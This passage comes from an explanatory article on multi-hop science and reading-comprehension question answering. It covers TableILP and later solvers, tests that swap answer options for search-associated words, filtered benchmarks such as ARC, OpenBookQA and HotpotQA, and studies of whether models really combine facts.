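| TableILP and PMI combined | 67.6% |
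| All three combined | 69.0% |

TableILP clearly beat the MLN solver but led the PMI solver by only about one question. The test was too small to show which of TableILP, PMI and IR was best. However, TableILP reached its score with about 7,600 rows of facts, while the PMI solver used 50 billion words.

The systems also made different mistakes. TableILP correctly answered 27 (54%) of the 50 questions that the PMI solver missed. Its overall score implies that it got about 66% of the rest right. The questions that word association got wrong were therefore only somewhat harder for TableILP than the others. TableILP scored 47.6% on the 52 questions that the IR solver missed.

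This is why combining the systems helped. A simple statistical model, trained on the development questions, chose an answer using each system's scores and some properties of TableILP's support graphs. The combination of all three beat the IR solver by 10.5 points. Its 7.5-point lead over TableILP alone is significant at the 90% level but not at 95%. Clark and colleagues had already reached 71.3% on these questions with their own combination of solvers, which included a preliminary version of TableILP that scored 43.8% by itself.

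### What the table structure adds

TableILP scored about ten points higher than the IR solver when both used the same facts. To check whether TableILP did well simply because its tables contained the right facts, Khashabi and colleagues turned the rows into ordinary sentences and gave them to the IR solver, which scored 51.2%.

They also removed parts of the system one at a time:

| Version of TableILP | Score |
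|---|---|
| Complete system | 61.5% |
| No relation matching | 55.6% |
| No Open IE tables | 52.3% |
| Only one row per answer | 51.0% |
| Word overlap instead of WordNet | 50.5% |

When TableILP could use only one row, it did no better than the IR solver with the same tables, so its advantage seems to come mainly from combining rows. Loose matching of meanings mattered just as much. The drop from removing relation matching is less certain, because chance could produce a six-point difference on 129 questions.

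However, the system usually combined rows without chaining facts across tables. The average support graph used 2.3 rows but only 1.3 tables. Since every graph uses at least one table, at most about 30% could have used more than one. Most correct answers therefore came from a single table, as in the sleet question, rather than from a longer path like the one from New York to June.

A second study, *What's in an Explanation?* (Jansen, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2016), found a similar advantage over search on 212 elementary science questions, using a collection of tables about twice as large. A search-based program got 39% with study guides and 43% with the tables written out as text. TableILP got 54% with the same tables, and STITCH, another program that combines table rows, got 56%. The researchers had excluded questions that were hard to explain in words, such as some that needed spatial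 or mathematical reasoning, so the set was probably easier than a full exam.

TableILP beat search over the same tables by at least 20 points on questions that asked for an example (70% against 48%), asked about properties (53% against 32%) or asked about causes (60% against 40%). On the 26 questions about processes, TableILP scored 36%, search 48% and STITCH 64%. TableILP trailed search by only about three questions, but STITCH's score suggests that the tables contained useful facts about processes that TableILP failed to use.

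### When the tables don't cover the question

TableILP did much worse on questions that its tables weren't designed for. It scored 85.0% on the 108 development questions, which guided the design of the tables, and 23.5 points lower on the hidden test. The PMI solver's score also fell, by 12.9 points, which suggests that the hidden questions were harder, but that probably explains only part of TableILP's fall.

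The gap was wider on ARC, which draws on science exams from many American states. Its hard part contains only questions that both the PMI and IR solvers had failed, which leaves an easy part that favours search, so combining the two parts gives a fairer comparison. Clark and colleagues' scores then work out at about 33% for TableILP and 49% for an IR solver that used a new collection of science sentences. They attribute TableILP's weakness to its low coverage of the necessary knowledge.

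*Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues, 2018) introduced OpenBookQA, a set of about 6,000 questions that usually require a science fact and some common knowledge. One asks which of four objects would let the most heat travel through. The answer is a steel spoon, because metal conducts heat and steel is a metal. TableILP is built to chain facts like these, but it gave no answer to 24% of the questions because its tables lacked the knowledge. It scored 23.4% on the test set, slightly below random guessing. If unanswered questions counted as wrong, it got roughly 31% of the others right.

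People scored about 92%. The comparison with other programs is less informative, because the question writers had to revise each question until a search program and a word-association program both got it wrong. The PMI solver scored 21.2% on these questions.

### When the program ignores the important words

Sometimes TableILP has the right facts but uses the wrong part of the question. One question asks how animals usually respond to a sudden drop in temperature, and the options are sweating, shivering, blinking and salivating. Khashabi, Khot and colleagues (2017) report in *Learning What is Essential in Questions* that TableILP matched only the word "animals" and chose a wrong answer. Its rules allowed this because a support graph needs only one word or phrase from the question. A true fact about animals and sweating would satisfy this rule but leave out the drop in temperature.

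The researchers asked crowd workers to mark the essential words in 2,223 science questions, defined as words that would alter a question's meaning if changed. Fewer than a third of the words qualified. The researchers then hid the most essential 12% of words from other people trying to answer the questions, which made about half the questions unanswerable. When they hid 80% of the non-essential words instead, 65% of the questions remained answerable.

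They next trained a program to predict which words were essential. When the IR solver searched with only those words, its score on 380 questions whose wrong options had been replaced rose from 61.8% to 66.8%. On 339 ordinary questions, it rose by only 1.2 points, to 59.1%. Removing unimportant words from a search seems to help more when the wrong options are likely to match those words.

TableILP required the support graph to include every word above a set level of importance. If no graph could do this, the program tried again with fewer required words, and eventually with none. In the temperature question, "drop" and "temperature" would be among the required words, so a graph that matched only "animals" would no longer be accepted if a better one existed.

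To test this, they took questions that TableILP had answered with a correct support graph and reworded them or added distracting words. In one, a fox growing thicker fur became an animal growing thicker hair. TableILP often failed on the new versions even though it still had the facts it needed, an example of oversensitivity. On 12 such questions that TableILP had failed, the new requirement corrected five (41.7%). Because the test included only failures, it couldn't show whether the requirement would also make correct answers wrong.

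### Replacing the hand-built tables

Later systems still searched for a support graph but used facts extracted automatically from text. *Answering Complex Questions Using Open Information Extraction* (Khot, Sabharwal and Clark, 2017) introduced the first of these, TupleInf, which uses Open IE facts like those in TableILP's four automatic tables. When asked which object in the solar system reflects light and is a satellite that orbits one planet, TupleInf can combine separate facts that the Moon reflects light, is a satellite and orbits a planet.

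TupleInf can't chain facts, because every fact in its support graph must connect the question directly to the answer. The researchers chose this restriction because automatically extracted facts have no column headers to show which connections make sense. The simpler system still did better than TableILP on a broad set of 1,304 fourth-grade questions, scoring 51.7% to 39.9%. When both systems had the same facts, TupleInf scored 47.5% and TableILP 42.1%. On the original New York test, their scores were almost the same, at 61.4% and 61.5%.

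Covering more questions didn't put TupleInf ahead of the search-based IR solver, which got 52.0% on the same 1,304 questions. TupleInf also still made errors from loose matching. When asked which gas humans need to breathe in order to live, it chose carbon dioxide because it matched "breathe" with "breathe out" in the fact that humans breathe out carbon dioxide.

SemanticILP, described in *Question Answering as Global Reasoning over Semantic Abstractions* (Khashabi, Khot and colleagues, 2018), makes more use of sentence structure. It runs existing language-analysis tools on a passage to identify, for example, who did what to whom and which phrases refer to the same thing, then looks for a support graph in the results. For science exams, it builds the passage from sentences found by the IR solver, so it still depends on search.

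In one example from the SemanticILP paper, a passage about football says that PSG purchased Neymar this season and calls Morata "the recent acquisition by Chelsea". The question is whom Chelsea purchased this season. BiDAF, a neural reading program, chose Neymar, whose name is close to "purchased" and "this season". SemanticILP can match "purchase" with "acquisition", identify Chelsea as the buyer, and choose Morata.

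SemanticILP scored 67.6% on the New York test, compared with 61.4% for TupleInf and 59.3% for the IR solver. On a larger set of 339 fourth-grade questions, it beat the best alternative, a version of BiDAF with extra training on exam questions, by only 2.3 points.

Irrelevant text could still lower SemanticILP's accuracy. In a check on 50 training questions, it improved as the passage grew to 12–15 sentences, then got worse as the researchers added more. A component with relatively loose requirements could answer many questions but was very sensitive to the extra sentences. Components with stricter requirements were less sensitive but found an answer less often.

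## What happened when wrong answers were replaced with words associated with the question?

Replacing the wrong options with words from a web search lowered the PMI solver's score by a third, the IR solver's by a fifth and TableILP's by an eighth.

Khashabi and colleagues concluded that TableILP is "substantially more robust" to this change than statistical correlation methods. The evidence for this is good in the comparison with the PMI solver but weak in the comparison with the IR solver.

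### How the researchers made the new options

The procedure is automatic, so nobody had to think up misleading words:

1. Search Bing, Microsoft's search engine, for the text of the question, and collect the snippets (the short extracts under the links) from the top 2,000 results.
2. Split the snippets into words and short phrases.
3. Discard stop words, special characters and any form of a word that is already in the question.
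4. Rank what is left by how often it occurs.
5. Replace the three wrong options with strings from the top of the list.

Without the third step, the most frequent string for the daylight question might well be "daylight". With it, the list contains words that often appear near the question's words but aren't in the question itself, such as "eastern", "history" and "years".

The researchers made ten sets of three wrong options for each question from its 30 most frequent strings. This turned the original 108 questions into 1,080.

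Replacing wrong answers automatically can accidentally produce a second right answer. In a random sample of the new questions, the researchers found that 3% had another option that should count as correct. A solver that chose this option every time would unfairly lose only about three points, so these questions can't explain the drops, which all exceed ten points. But three points is a lot compared with some of the differences between solvers.

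### Scores before and after

Khashabi and colleagues published the original scores and the absolute and relative drops. The "after" scores and chance-corrected drops below are calculated from those figures, using a chance level of 25%.

| Solver | Before | After | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Chance-corrected drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR solver | 70.7% | 56.9% | 13.8 points | 19.5% | 30% |
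| PMI solver | 73.6% | 49.2% | 24.4 points | 33.2% | 50% |
| TableILP | 85.0% | 74.5% | 10.5 points | 12.3% | 17.5% |

The PMI solver scored 2.9 points higher than the IR solver on the original questions. After the wrong answers were replaced with words associated with the question, it scored 7.7 points lower than the IR solver, and its margin over random guessing fell by half.

The solver also still got almost half of the questions right, which is perhaps surprising given that the wrong options came from a list of associated words. One likely reason is that the procedure ranks words by their raw frequency in the snippets. "Years" may rank high partly because it is common everywhere, and PMI corrects for that. Ranking the words by PMI would probably have lowered the solver's score.

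The drops are also net figures, because each change removes three old distractors as well as adding three new ones. If the PMI solver originally chose a plausible wrong option, removing it might lead the solver to the right answer. The solver may therefore have lost more right answers than the 24.4-point drop suggests and gained some others. Khashabi and colleagues didn't report gains and losses separately. They also had no control version whose new distractors were unassociated with the question, so the drop doesn't show how much of the loss came from association.

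Whether TableILP held up better than the IR solver depends on the measure. TableILP lost less on all three measures in the table, but its share of wrong answers rose by 70%, from 15.0% to 25.5%, while the IR solver's rose by 47%, from 29.3% to 43.1%. The PMI solver's errors nearly doubled. Proportional increase isn't a better measure than the others, because a system that starts with few errors can easily have a large one.

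### How much could be due to chance?

The test's 1,080 questions include ten versions of each original question, all with the same wording and right answer, so we learn less from those ten than we would from ten unrelated questions. If a solver has strong evidence for "June", it will probably choose "June" over most of the ten sets of wrong answers, but if the evidence is weak, it may get most of the ten versions wrong.

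*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example from MGSM, a mathematics test with 250 problems, each in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 items as independent gave a standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a score, of 0.86 points. Grouping the ten versions of each problem raised it to 1.62 points.

The standard correction, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) explains, is to divide the number of items by the design effect:

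DEFF = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of items in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same group. If the results are unrelated, *ρ* is 0 and every item counts in full. If they are always identical, *ρ* is 1 and each group counts as one item.

Miller's figures for MGSM imply a design effect of about 3.5 and a *ρ* of about 0.28. If results on the versions of each science question were similarly correlated, the 1,080 versions would provide as much information as about 300 independent questions. TableILP's score of 74.5% would then have a 95% margin of error of about 4.9 points. The margin would be 2.6 points if all the versions were independent, and 8.2 points if the ten versions of each question always gave the same result.

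Making more versions wouldn't help much, because as *m* grows, the effective number of questions approaches 108/*ρ*, about 380 in this example. Adding more original questions would help more. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) studies how the precision of a test depends on where its items come from as well as how many there are.

The drops are less certain than the new scores, because each drop also depends on an original score from only 108 answers. Khashabi and colleagues gave no margins of error for the drops, but the published figures set some limits.

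The PMI solver's average drop of 24.4 points is very unlikely to be due to chance, however closely related the ten new versions of each question are. This can be checked by treating each original question as a single observation, with its drop defined as the solver's score on the original minus its average score on the ten new versions. Each drop lies between −1 and 1, and the average is 0.244, so the standard deviation is at most 0.97. The standard error over 108 questions is therefore at most 0.97/√108, or 9.3 points, which gives a 95% margin of at most about 18 points, smaller than the drop itself.

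The difference between the IR solver and TableILP is much less certain. Their drops differ by 3.3 points, equivalent to fewer than four of the 108 original questions. When two systems have answered the same questions, Miller recommends comparing them question by question, which removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder for both. In such a comparison, a 3.3-point difference would be significant at the 95% level only if the per-question differences between the two solvers' drops had a standard deviation below about 0.17, or less than two versions out of ten. These solvers often fail on different questions, so the actual standard deviation is almost certainly higher.

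If the IR solver had chosen all of the accidental right answers and TableILP none, those answers would account for most of the 3.3 points.

The 13.9-point difference between the PMI solver and TableILP is easier to trust. It would be significant even if the standard deviation were as high as 0.74. This calculation uses the normal approximation, which can be unreliable for small tests. *Position* (2025), a paper on the statistics of language-model evaluations, found that of several methods tried on simulated tests with grouped questions, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups gave intervals with the right coverage across sample sizes. That is a reason to be wary of borderline results on 108 questions, though the PMI solver's drop isn't one of them.

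### Questions that shaped the tables

All of the new questions came from the 108 development questions, which the researchers had used when they designed TableILP's tables. Jauhar, Turney and Hovy (2016) report in *TabMCQ* that Turney and a colleague built most of the tables by hand. They designed most of the tables to cover topics and facts from this exam, and added related facts once they had found a coherent topic. For a different program, the researchers matched 77 of the 108 questions to the tables by hand. This suggests that the tables had relevant facts for at least 71% of the questions in the perturbation test.

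TableILP scored 23.5 points higher on these questions than on the hidden test, while the IR and PMI solvers scored about 12 and 13 points higher. Those two solvers had no tables to fit to the questions, so about 11 points of TableILP's gain probably come from the design of its tables.

The same loss is a smaller percentage of a higher starting score. If each solver had lost the same number of points from its hidden-test score instead, the chance-corrected drops would be 29% for TableILP, 41% for the IR solver and 68% for the PMI solver. The order would be the same, but all three would look more fragile. Nobody knows whether they would have lost the same number of points, because Khashabi and colleagues didn't change the options in the hidden test.

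TableILP's loss on unfamiliar questions could be smaller, or it could be larger because the system is more likely to choose an irrelevant word when its tables lack the right facts.

But the tables can also support the original wrong options. "December" is in the same column as "June", while "history" may not be in any relevant table. So replacing "December" with "history" could help TableILP when it has only some of the facts it needs.

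A suitable test would use questions that hadn't influenced the tables, such as the 1,304 on which Khot and colleagues compared TableILP with TupleInf. With the ordinary options, the PMI solver scored 54.1% on those questions and TableILP scored 39.9%. If TableILP's score dropped by 10.5 points on these questions with the new options, it would lose about 70% of its accuracy above chance, so results from the development questions are weak evidence of how robust it would be on a broader exam.

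### Words that suit some solvers' weaknesses

Words that appear often in search results for a question are likely to mislead the PMI and IR solvers, but the procedure doesn't select for words that would mislead TableILP.

A tester could take wrong options from the table rows that best match the question. For the daylight question, "summer solstice" would work well. It is plainly wrong because it isn't a month, but a single row could connect it to the longest period of daylight. TableILP needs a longer chain to reach "June". It might still score "June" higher because it prefers a month, but "summer solstice" would be a harder test than "history". Khashabi and colleagues didn't try such distractors, so TableILP's smaller drop may partly reflect the words they chose.

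This objection weakens the comparison between solvers, because the test targeted the weaknesses of some and not others. The result for the PMI solver still holds. That solver chooses answers by word association, so associated words should mislead it, and in the experiment ordinary frequent words from a web search were enough to remove half of its accuracy above chance.

### Why TableILP lost points too

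A program could answer the changed daylight question just by checking which option is a month. The same shortcut works on any question whose new options are all of the wrong type, so a high score on these questions is better evidence that a system checks answer types than that it chains facts.

A system that checked answer types perfectly should score higher on the changed questions, because many of them would be easier. But TableILP's score fell, which Khashabi and colleagues attribute to imperfect matching of answer types. The program's settings could allow this.

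TableILP adds a bonus of 1.5 to a support graph's score for the right type of answer, based on the two words or phrases that follow "which" in the question. The daylight question contains "which month", so a graph for "June" can get the bonus. A question that begins "Sleet, rain, snow, and hail are forms of" doesn't contain "which", so no option can get the bonus.

Even when the bonus applies, other matches can outweigh it. Two well-matched question words can each add as much as 1.3 points to a graph for an option of the wrong type, although penalties for using extra rows offset some of this.

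The new options may also have matched the tables by accident. A web search for a question about plants would probably return words such as "leaves" and "roots", and elementary science tables are likely to have rows about both.

Khashabi and colleagues say the changes typically make questions much easier for people. The daylight example makes this believable, but they report no human scores. Some of the other new options may be less obviously wrong than "history".

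Replacing New York with New Zealand in the original daylight question would test more directly whether a system follows the chain of facts, because all four options are months and a type check can't find the answer. A system that follows the facts should change its answer. *TableILP* (Khashabi, Roth and colleagues, 2016), a set of slides adapted from the first author's talk, adds another variation, replacing "longest period of daylight" with "shortest night". That edit alone leaves the answer as June, so the system should keep its answer. Neither the paper nor the slides give scores for these changed questions, so it is unknown whether TableILP would have answered them correctly.

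### Later use of the changed questions

AI2 released the changed questions as a dataset and described it as a good measure of robustness. The release lets researchers test other systems on the same options. Rerunning the procedure would probably give different words, because search results change over time.

Later use of the dataset seems to have been limited. Khashabi and colleagues returned to it in 2017, in their work on essential question words, and split it into 700 training questions and 380 test questions. Many of these are versions of the same original question. The IR solver gained five points when it searched with only the essential words, which amounts to 19 test questions. Two original questions with ten versions each could account for this gain.

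The 2017 scores also show why a perturbation test needs the original questions for comparison. The changed questions came from the development set, which was easier than the hidden test's 129 ordinary questions. The IR solver had scored 70.7% on the development set with the original options. It scored 61.8% on the changed test questions and 59.1% on the ordinary ones, and comparing only those two scores might suggest that the associated words had helped.

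The 2017 study didn't report a score for TableILP on this dataset. Khashabi's doctoral thesis, *Reasoning-Driven Question-Answering* (2019), repeats the 2016 results. It adds that curated tables can be hard to build, that some knowledge may not fit into them, and that longer chains of reasoning can make a system's decisions more brittle. The slides refer to a later demonstration with systems based on BERT, but give no scores. So the published evidence for TableILP's robustness to changed options seems to come from the single test in 2016.

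## Do questions meant to need several facts really need them?

Besides replacing the wrong options, researchers can counter a shortcut by discarding the questions it can answer. AI2 tried this in 2018 with ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, which has 7,787 science questions from American exams for grades three to nine. Clark and colleagues ran the IR and PMI solvers on all of them. The 2,590 questions that both solvers got wrong became the Challenge Set, and the other 5,197 became the Easy Set.

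### What the ARC filter did

Clark and colleagues then scored several systems on each set's test questions, 3,548 in all. Two of these systems, DGEM and BiDAF, are neural networks that read sentences found by a search.

| System | Easy Set | Challenge Set |
|---|---|---|
| PMI solver (used as a filter) | 77.8% | 2.0% |
| IR solver (used as a filter) | 74.5% | 1.0% |
| IR solver with a different corpus | 62.6% | 20.3% |
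| TupleInf | 60.8% | 23.8% |
| DGEM | 59.0% | 27.1% |
| BiDAF | 50.1% | 26.5% |
| TableILP | 36.2% | 27.0% |
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% |

No system did significantly better than guessing on the Challenge Set, where the margin of error was 2.5 points. The PMI and IR solvers in the first two rows score near zero because the researchers chose questions that both solvers got wrong, so their scores aren't evidence that they are bad at hard questions. The few points they have come from ties.

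The third row is more informative because the IR solver used a new corpus of 14 million science sentences. If its failures had been specific to the old corpus, its score could have recovered, but it rose only to 20.3%, still below chance. Clark and colleagues suggest that both corpora contain sentences that support the same wrong options.

The two solvers also failed together more often than unrelated errors would explain. Over the whole test portion, the PMI solver got about 53% of the questions right and the IR solver about 50%. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have failed on just under a quarter of the questions, but both failed on a third. Some questions are therefore hard for both methods, although part of the overlap may come from the web corpus they shared.

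A Challenge question doesn't necessarily need several facts. One asks which element makes up most of the air we breathe: carbon, nitrogen, oxygen or argon. Answering it takes only one fact, that air is mostly nitrogen. The question probably got through the filter because people often write about breathing oxygen, which leads systems that rely on word co-occurrence to the wrong option.

Other Challenge questions do seem to need a chain of facts. For example, competition for food is the answer to a question about what will prompt an animal's fight-or-flight response. The new corpus has few sentences connecting the two directly, but it has several describing competition as a threat and several describing threats as triggers of the response. From a sample, Clark and colleagues estimated that the corpus mentions knowledge relevant to about 95% of the Challenge questions.

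The low scores of the other systems are partly a side effect of the filter. Nearly all of them, though not TableILP, start with a simple word search like the IR solver's. Such a search favours sentences that resemble the question over sentences that each match only part of it but together explain the answer. Even a system that could chain facts perfectly would fail if the search didn't retrieve the right ones.

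Later in 2018, the best score on the Challenge Set was 33.9%, from a small neural network that Mihaylov and colleagues had built to compare the question with each option, without looking up any facts. Language models have since nearly solved the set, with OpenAI reporting 96.3% for GPT-4 in 2023. That score shows that GPT-4 can answer the questions, but not whether it combined facts to do so. Its training text may have stated many of the answers directly, and ARC's questions have been public since 2018.

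### Writing questions from two facts

OpenBookQA, the set that includes the steel-spoon question, was built from facts instead of existing exams. Mihaylov and colleagues gave each crowd worker one fact from a "book" of 1,326 elementary science facts. The worker added a second, commonly known fact, combined the two into a new statement, and turned that into a question with four options. After the question got past a filter of search and word-association programs, five other people tried it, and the researchers kept it if at least four answered correctly. This left 5,957 of 8,140 questions.

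As with ARC, the filter explains some of the low scores. TupleInf, which matches words in much the same way as the filter's search program, scored 17.9%. The PMI solver and TableILP scored higher than that but still below chance. Access to the book raised TupleInf's score to 26.6%.

The filter left in shortcuts that the two programs don't use. Mihaylov and colleagues trained a network that saw the answer options but not the question. It scored 49.6%, about twice the chance level. An option such as "flying cats" is unlikely to be the right answer to any science question, and a network can learn this from a few thousand examples. A network that did compare the options with the question scored 50.2%, so reading the question helped very little.

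The researchers also found that 21 questions in a sample of 100 could be answered without the fact from the book. One worker, given the fact that clouds produce rain, asked what clouds are like on a rainy day: low, white, small or gray. People can answer that from everyday experience.

Giving the facts to a trained model provides better evidence that they matter. The model scored 55.8% with the book fact for each question and 76.9% when it also had the worker's second fact. But the second fact sometimes contains the answer's words. For a question about the moon's surface, the book fact is that it has many craters, and the second fact is that craters are large cavities caused by explosions. The right option is that the surface contains large cavities caused by explosions, which word matching could find from the second fact alone. The main results include no model that received only the second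 fact, so they don't show how much of the gain came from combining the two.

### How an answer's type can settle a question

A multi-hop question is meant to require combining two or more facts. Several large collections of such questions appeared in 2017 and 2018, all with text for the program to read. The questions in one collection, WikiHop, seem to need more than one Wikipedia article. But according to Clark and colleagues, WikiHop's creators estimated that about 44% of its answerable questions need only one hop.

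HotpotQA (2018) is larger, with about 113,000 questions. Crowd workers saw two Wikipedia articles and wrote a question that needed both. In the standard test, the program receives the two source paragraphs and eight distractor paragraphs that share words with the question. The workers hadn't seen the distractors, so they couldn't check that their questions still needed both sources.

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, give an example about the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala, a nature reserve in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The question asks what people used to call the animal that the reserve protects. The intended route has two steps:

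1. One source paragraph states that the reserve was set up to protect the habitat of the bonobo.
2. The other states that the bonobo was formerly called the pygmy chimpanzee.

However, only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal. A program can look for an animal with a former name and find "pygmy chimpanzee" without using the reserve. The changed daylight question from 2016 has the same weakness, because June is the only month in it. To make the first step necessary, a tester would need to add a paragraph about another animal that has changed its name.

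To see how common this is, Min and colleagues built a version of BERT that can't combine paragraphs. It reads each paragraph separately, proposes an answer, and rates how likely the paragraph is to contain one. Its final answer is the one from the highest-rated paragraph. They scored the model by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. If *P* is the share of words in the model's answer that are in the right answer, and *R* is the share of words in the right answer that the model gave, F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Answering just "chimpanzee" in the example would earn 0.67.

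The single-paragraph model scored 67.1 out of 100, while the best published system at the time scored 69.8. It still scored 52.1 when the researchers cut each question to five words, starting at the question word. For the bonobo question, that leaves "What is the former name".

People also do nearly as well without the second paragraph. On 200 questions like the bonobo one, where something named in one paragraph leads to the other, graduate students scored 87.4 when given all ten paragraphs. A different group scored 82.1 without the source paragraph that doesn't contain the answer.

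Min and colleagues then sorted 100 of these questions by hand:

| What the question needs | Share |
|---|---|
| Both source paragraphs | 27% |
| One paragraph, because the distractors are weak | 35% |
| One paragraph, because part of the question is redundant | 26% |
| One paragraph, because the question was never in two parts | 8% |
| Unclear (wrong or ambiguous answer) | 4% |

With a sample of 100, the 27% could be off by about nine points. The bonobo question belongs in the second row, and better distractors could fix it. They couldn't fix a question in the third row, such as one asking which American industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures. The company had only one founder, so the shipbuilding clue is unnecessary whatever the other paragraphs contain.

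Questions that compare two things more often needed several facts. The single-paragraph model scored close to chance on questions like "Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively?", because the two dates are in different articles.

Whether a question needs chaining therefore depends on the supplied text as well as the wording. When the single-paragraph model had to search all of Wikipedia, its score fell to 38.4. In that setting, the bonobo question does need two steps, and part of the chaining happens during the search rather than during reading. The question doesn't mention bonobos, so a word search won't find the paragraph with the answer.

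### Testing whether a model takes the shortcut

The single-paragraph model shows that a shortcut exists, but not that other models use it. A model that receives all ten paragraphs might follow the intended chain even when it doesn't have to. An ordinary test score doesn't distinguish between whether a question needs chaining and whether a system does it.

Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, found that 26 of 50 sampled questions had shortcuts that let a model skip part of the intended reasoning. One of their examples asks what the father of the goalkeeper Kasper Schmeichel was voted to be by the IFFHS, a football statistics body, in 1992. The intended chain goes from Kasper to his father, Peter Schmeichel, and then to "World's Best Goalkeeper". But only one supplied paragraph mentions an IFFHS vote in 1992, so a model can find the answer without identifying the father.

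They blocked the shortcut by adding a false trail:

1. Copy the source paragraph that contains the answer.
2. Replace the answer with a similar one, such as "World's Best Defender".
3. Replace the name that connects the two source paragraphs, so that the copy is about someone or something else.
4. Add a real paragraph that mentions the new name, so that an isolated name doesn't give the copy away.

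The right answer stays the same, and a reader who knows the question is about Peter Schmeichel can ignore the copy. In a check of 50 altered examples, none of the false answers contradicted the true one.

Adding four such copies for each source paragraph containing the answer reduced a strong model's share of exactly correct answers from 42.3% to 26.7%. For 96.3% of the questions that the model had answered correctly before and now got wrong, its new answer came at least partly from one of the copies. The copies match the question's last step and fail only on the first, so this is good evidence that the model had been using the shortcut.

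Jiang and Bansal also built a model with two explicit steps, trained to find the connecting name before the answer. Its score fell from 47.7% to 34.7%, a relative drop of 27%. The design helped, but the model can evidently still get many of its answers in one step.

Training on altered questions raised the ordinary model's score on the altered test to 37.7%. This gain doesn't prove that the model learned to chain facts, because Min and colleagues found a similar recovery in a model that can't. When they replaced the eight distractors with paragraphs that their single-paragraph model rated as likely to contain an answer, its F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8. After training on distractors of the same kind, it scored 60.1. The model still read one paragraph at a time, so it must have found other clues.

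### Finding both facts without connecting them

HotpotQA asks a program to identify the facts that support its answer, but a program can find these facts without connecting them. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, call this disconnected reasoning. Their example asks which country became independent in the year the Cold War began. A program could find the only sentence about the Cold War and, separately, the only sentence that gives a date for a country's independence. It would then answer "India" and cite both facts without checking that the two years are the same.

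One test for a question with two supporting facts is to run the model on the text twice, once without the first fact and once without the second, and take the answer it gives with more confidence. If that answer is right, the model can answer the question correctly without both facts in the text.

XLNet, a large language model of the time, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA. By this test, only 17.5 of those points came from combining facts, about the same as for a much simpler and older network. Most of XLNet's apparent improvement over that network was in disconnected reasoning. As a check, the researchers applied the test to a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time, and it correctly attributed nearly all of that version's score to disconnected reasoning.

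Identifying the supporting facts without connecting them was even easier. A model trained to identify the two source paragraphs scored 91.2 F1, although it never saw both together. A correct list of sources is therefore weak evidence that a model connected the facts.

The method can also underestimate a model. If a model already knows that the Cold War began in 1947, it can connect that date to India's independence even after the tester removes the sentence about the Cold War. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge this problem. It is more serious for today's language models because they know far more than earlier ones.

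One remedy is to test whether a model can tell when the text is insufficient. Each question comes in three versions, one with both facts and two with one fact missing. The model must recognise which versions lack necessary information, and it gets no credit for the answer if it misjudges any of them. This lowered the score that XLNet could reach by disconnected reasoning, which means answering without combining the facts, from 59.8 to 40.7. The shortcut therefore still earned about two-thirds of its earlier score.

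### Do language models combine facts they have learned?

Language models can often answer multi-hop questions from facts they learned in training, without any supplied text. This creates another possible shortcut, a direct association between the first and last entities in the chain. For example, if asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model could go from Johansson to 1984 and from 1984 to the Los Angeles Games. It could also answer "the United States" because Johansson is American and her name often appears near the country's.

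Models usually do well on questions meant to need several facts when they write out the intermediate steps, a method called chain of thought. To test whether a model can combine facts internally, researchers make it answer without writing those steps. Real facts are poorly suited to this test because researchers can't easily check whether the training data already contained the combined answer.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided the problem by inventing the facts. For example, they taught four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, that Russ is married to Hay and, separately, that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The training also included the combined question for 450 such pairs of facts, to teach the models what to do, but not for the other 243 pairs. When asked where Russ's spouse was born, the models did well if they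 could write out the steps, but were at chance if they had to answer immediately, even though they knew both facts.

The models did better when the two facts had appeared in the same training document. But they may again have relied on a direct association, because Russ and Showing then occur near each other.

In a third experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B on only the first fact, such as an invented person's favourite programming language, and relied on what the model had already learned for the second, such as who created that language. No text had connected the invented person with the real creator, so their co-occurrence can't easily explain correct answers. The model answered about 20% of these questions correctly without writing out any intermediate steps, well above chance. It had learned the second fact in about 65% of cases, so if none of its correct answers were guesses,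 it combined the facts in roughly three out of ten cases where it had learned both. This shows that a language model can combine two facts internally, though not reliably.

Balesni and colleagues leave open why a real second fact works when an invented one doesn't, but a later experiment suggests an explanation. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small eight-layer model on made-up symbols. The model learned every fact on its own, and some facts also as parts of two-step questions. It eventually answered new two-step questions correctly if the second fact had already appeared in a two-step question during training. If it had learned the second fact only on its own, its accuracy stayed near chance however long it trained.

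The model failed on some two-step questions because of the order of its layers. For a one-step question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only pass it on. For a two-step question, the lower layers find the middle item, and the upper layers must then look up the second fact. The upper layers never learned to do this for facts the model had seen only on their own. When Zhang and colleagues changed the design so that the information went through the same layers twice, the model succeeded on all the kinds of two-step question.

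Real facts about programming languages had probably appeared as second steps many times in ordinary text, while the invented facts about Hay had not. This would explain both earlier results, although nobody has tested it directly in a large model.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found a similar limit in ordinary English. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models correctly gave about 97% of single facts, such as a birthday, but only about 1% of two-step facts, such as a friend's birthday. The researchers then added two-step statements about some of the people to the training text. For those people, accuracy on questions left out of the final stage of training rose as high as 78%. For everyone else, it stayed at 1–2% in all nine formats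 they tried. Accuracy on three-step questions stayed at that level for both groups. The researchers conclude that the models had learned associations for particular people rather than a general way of combining facts.

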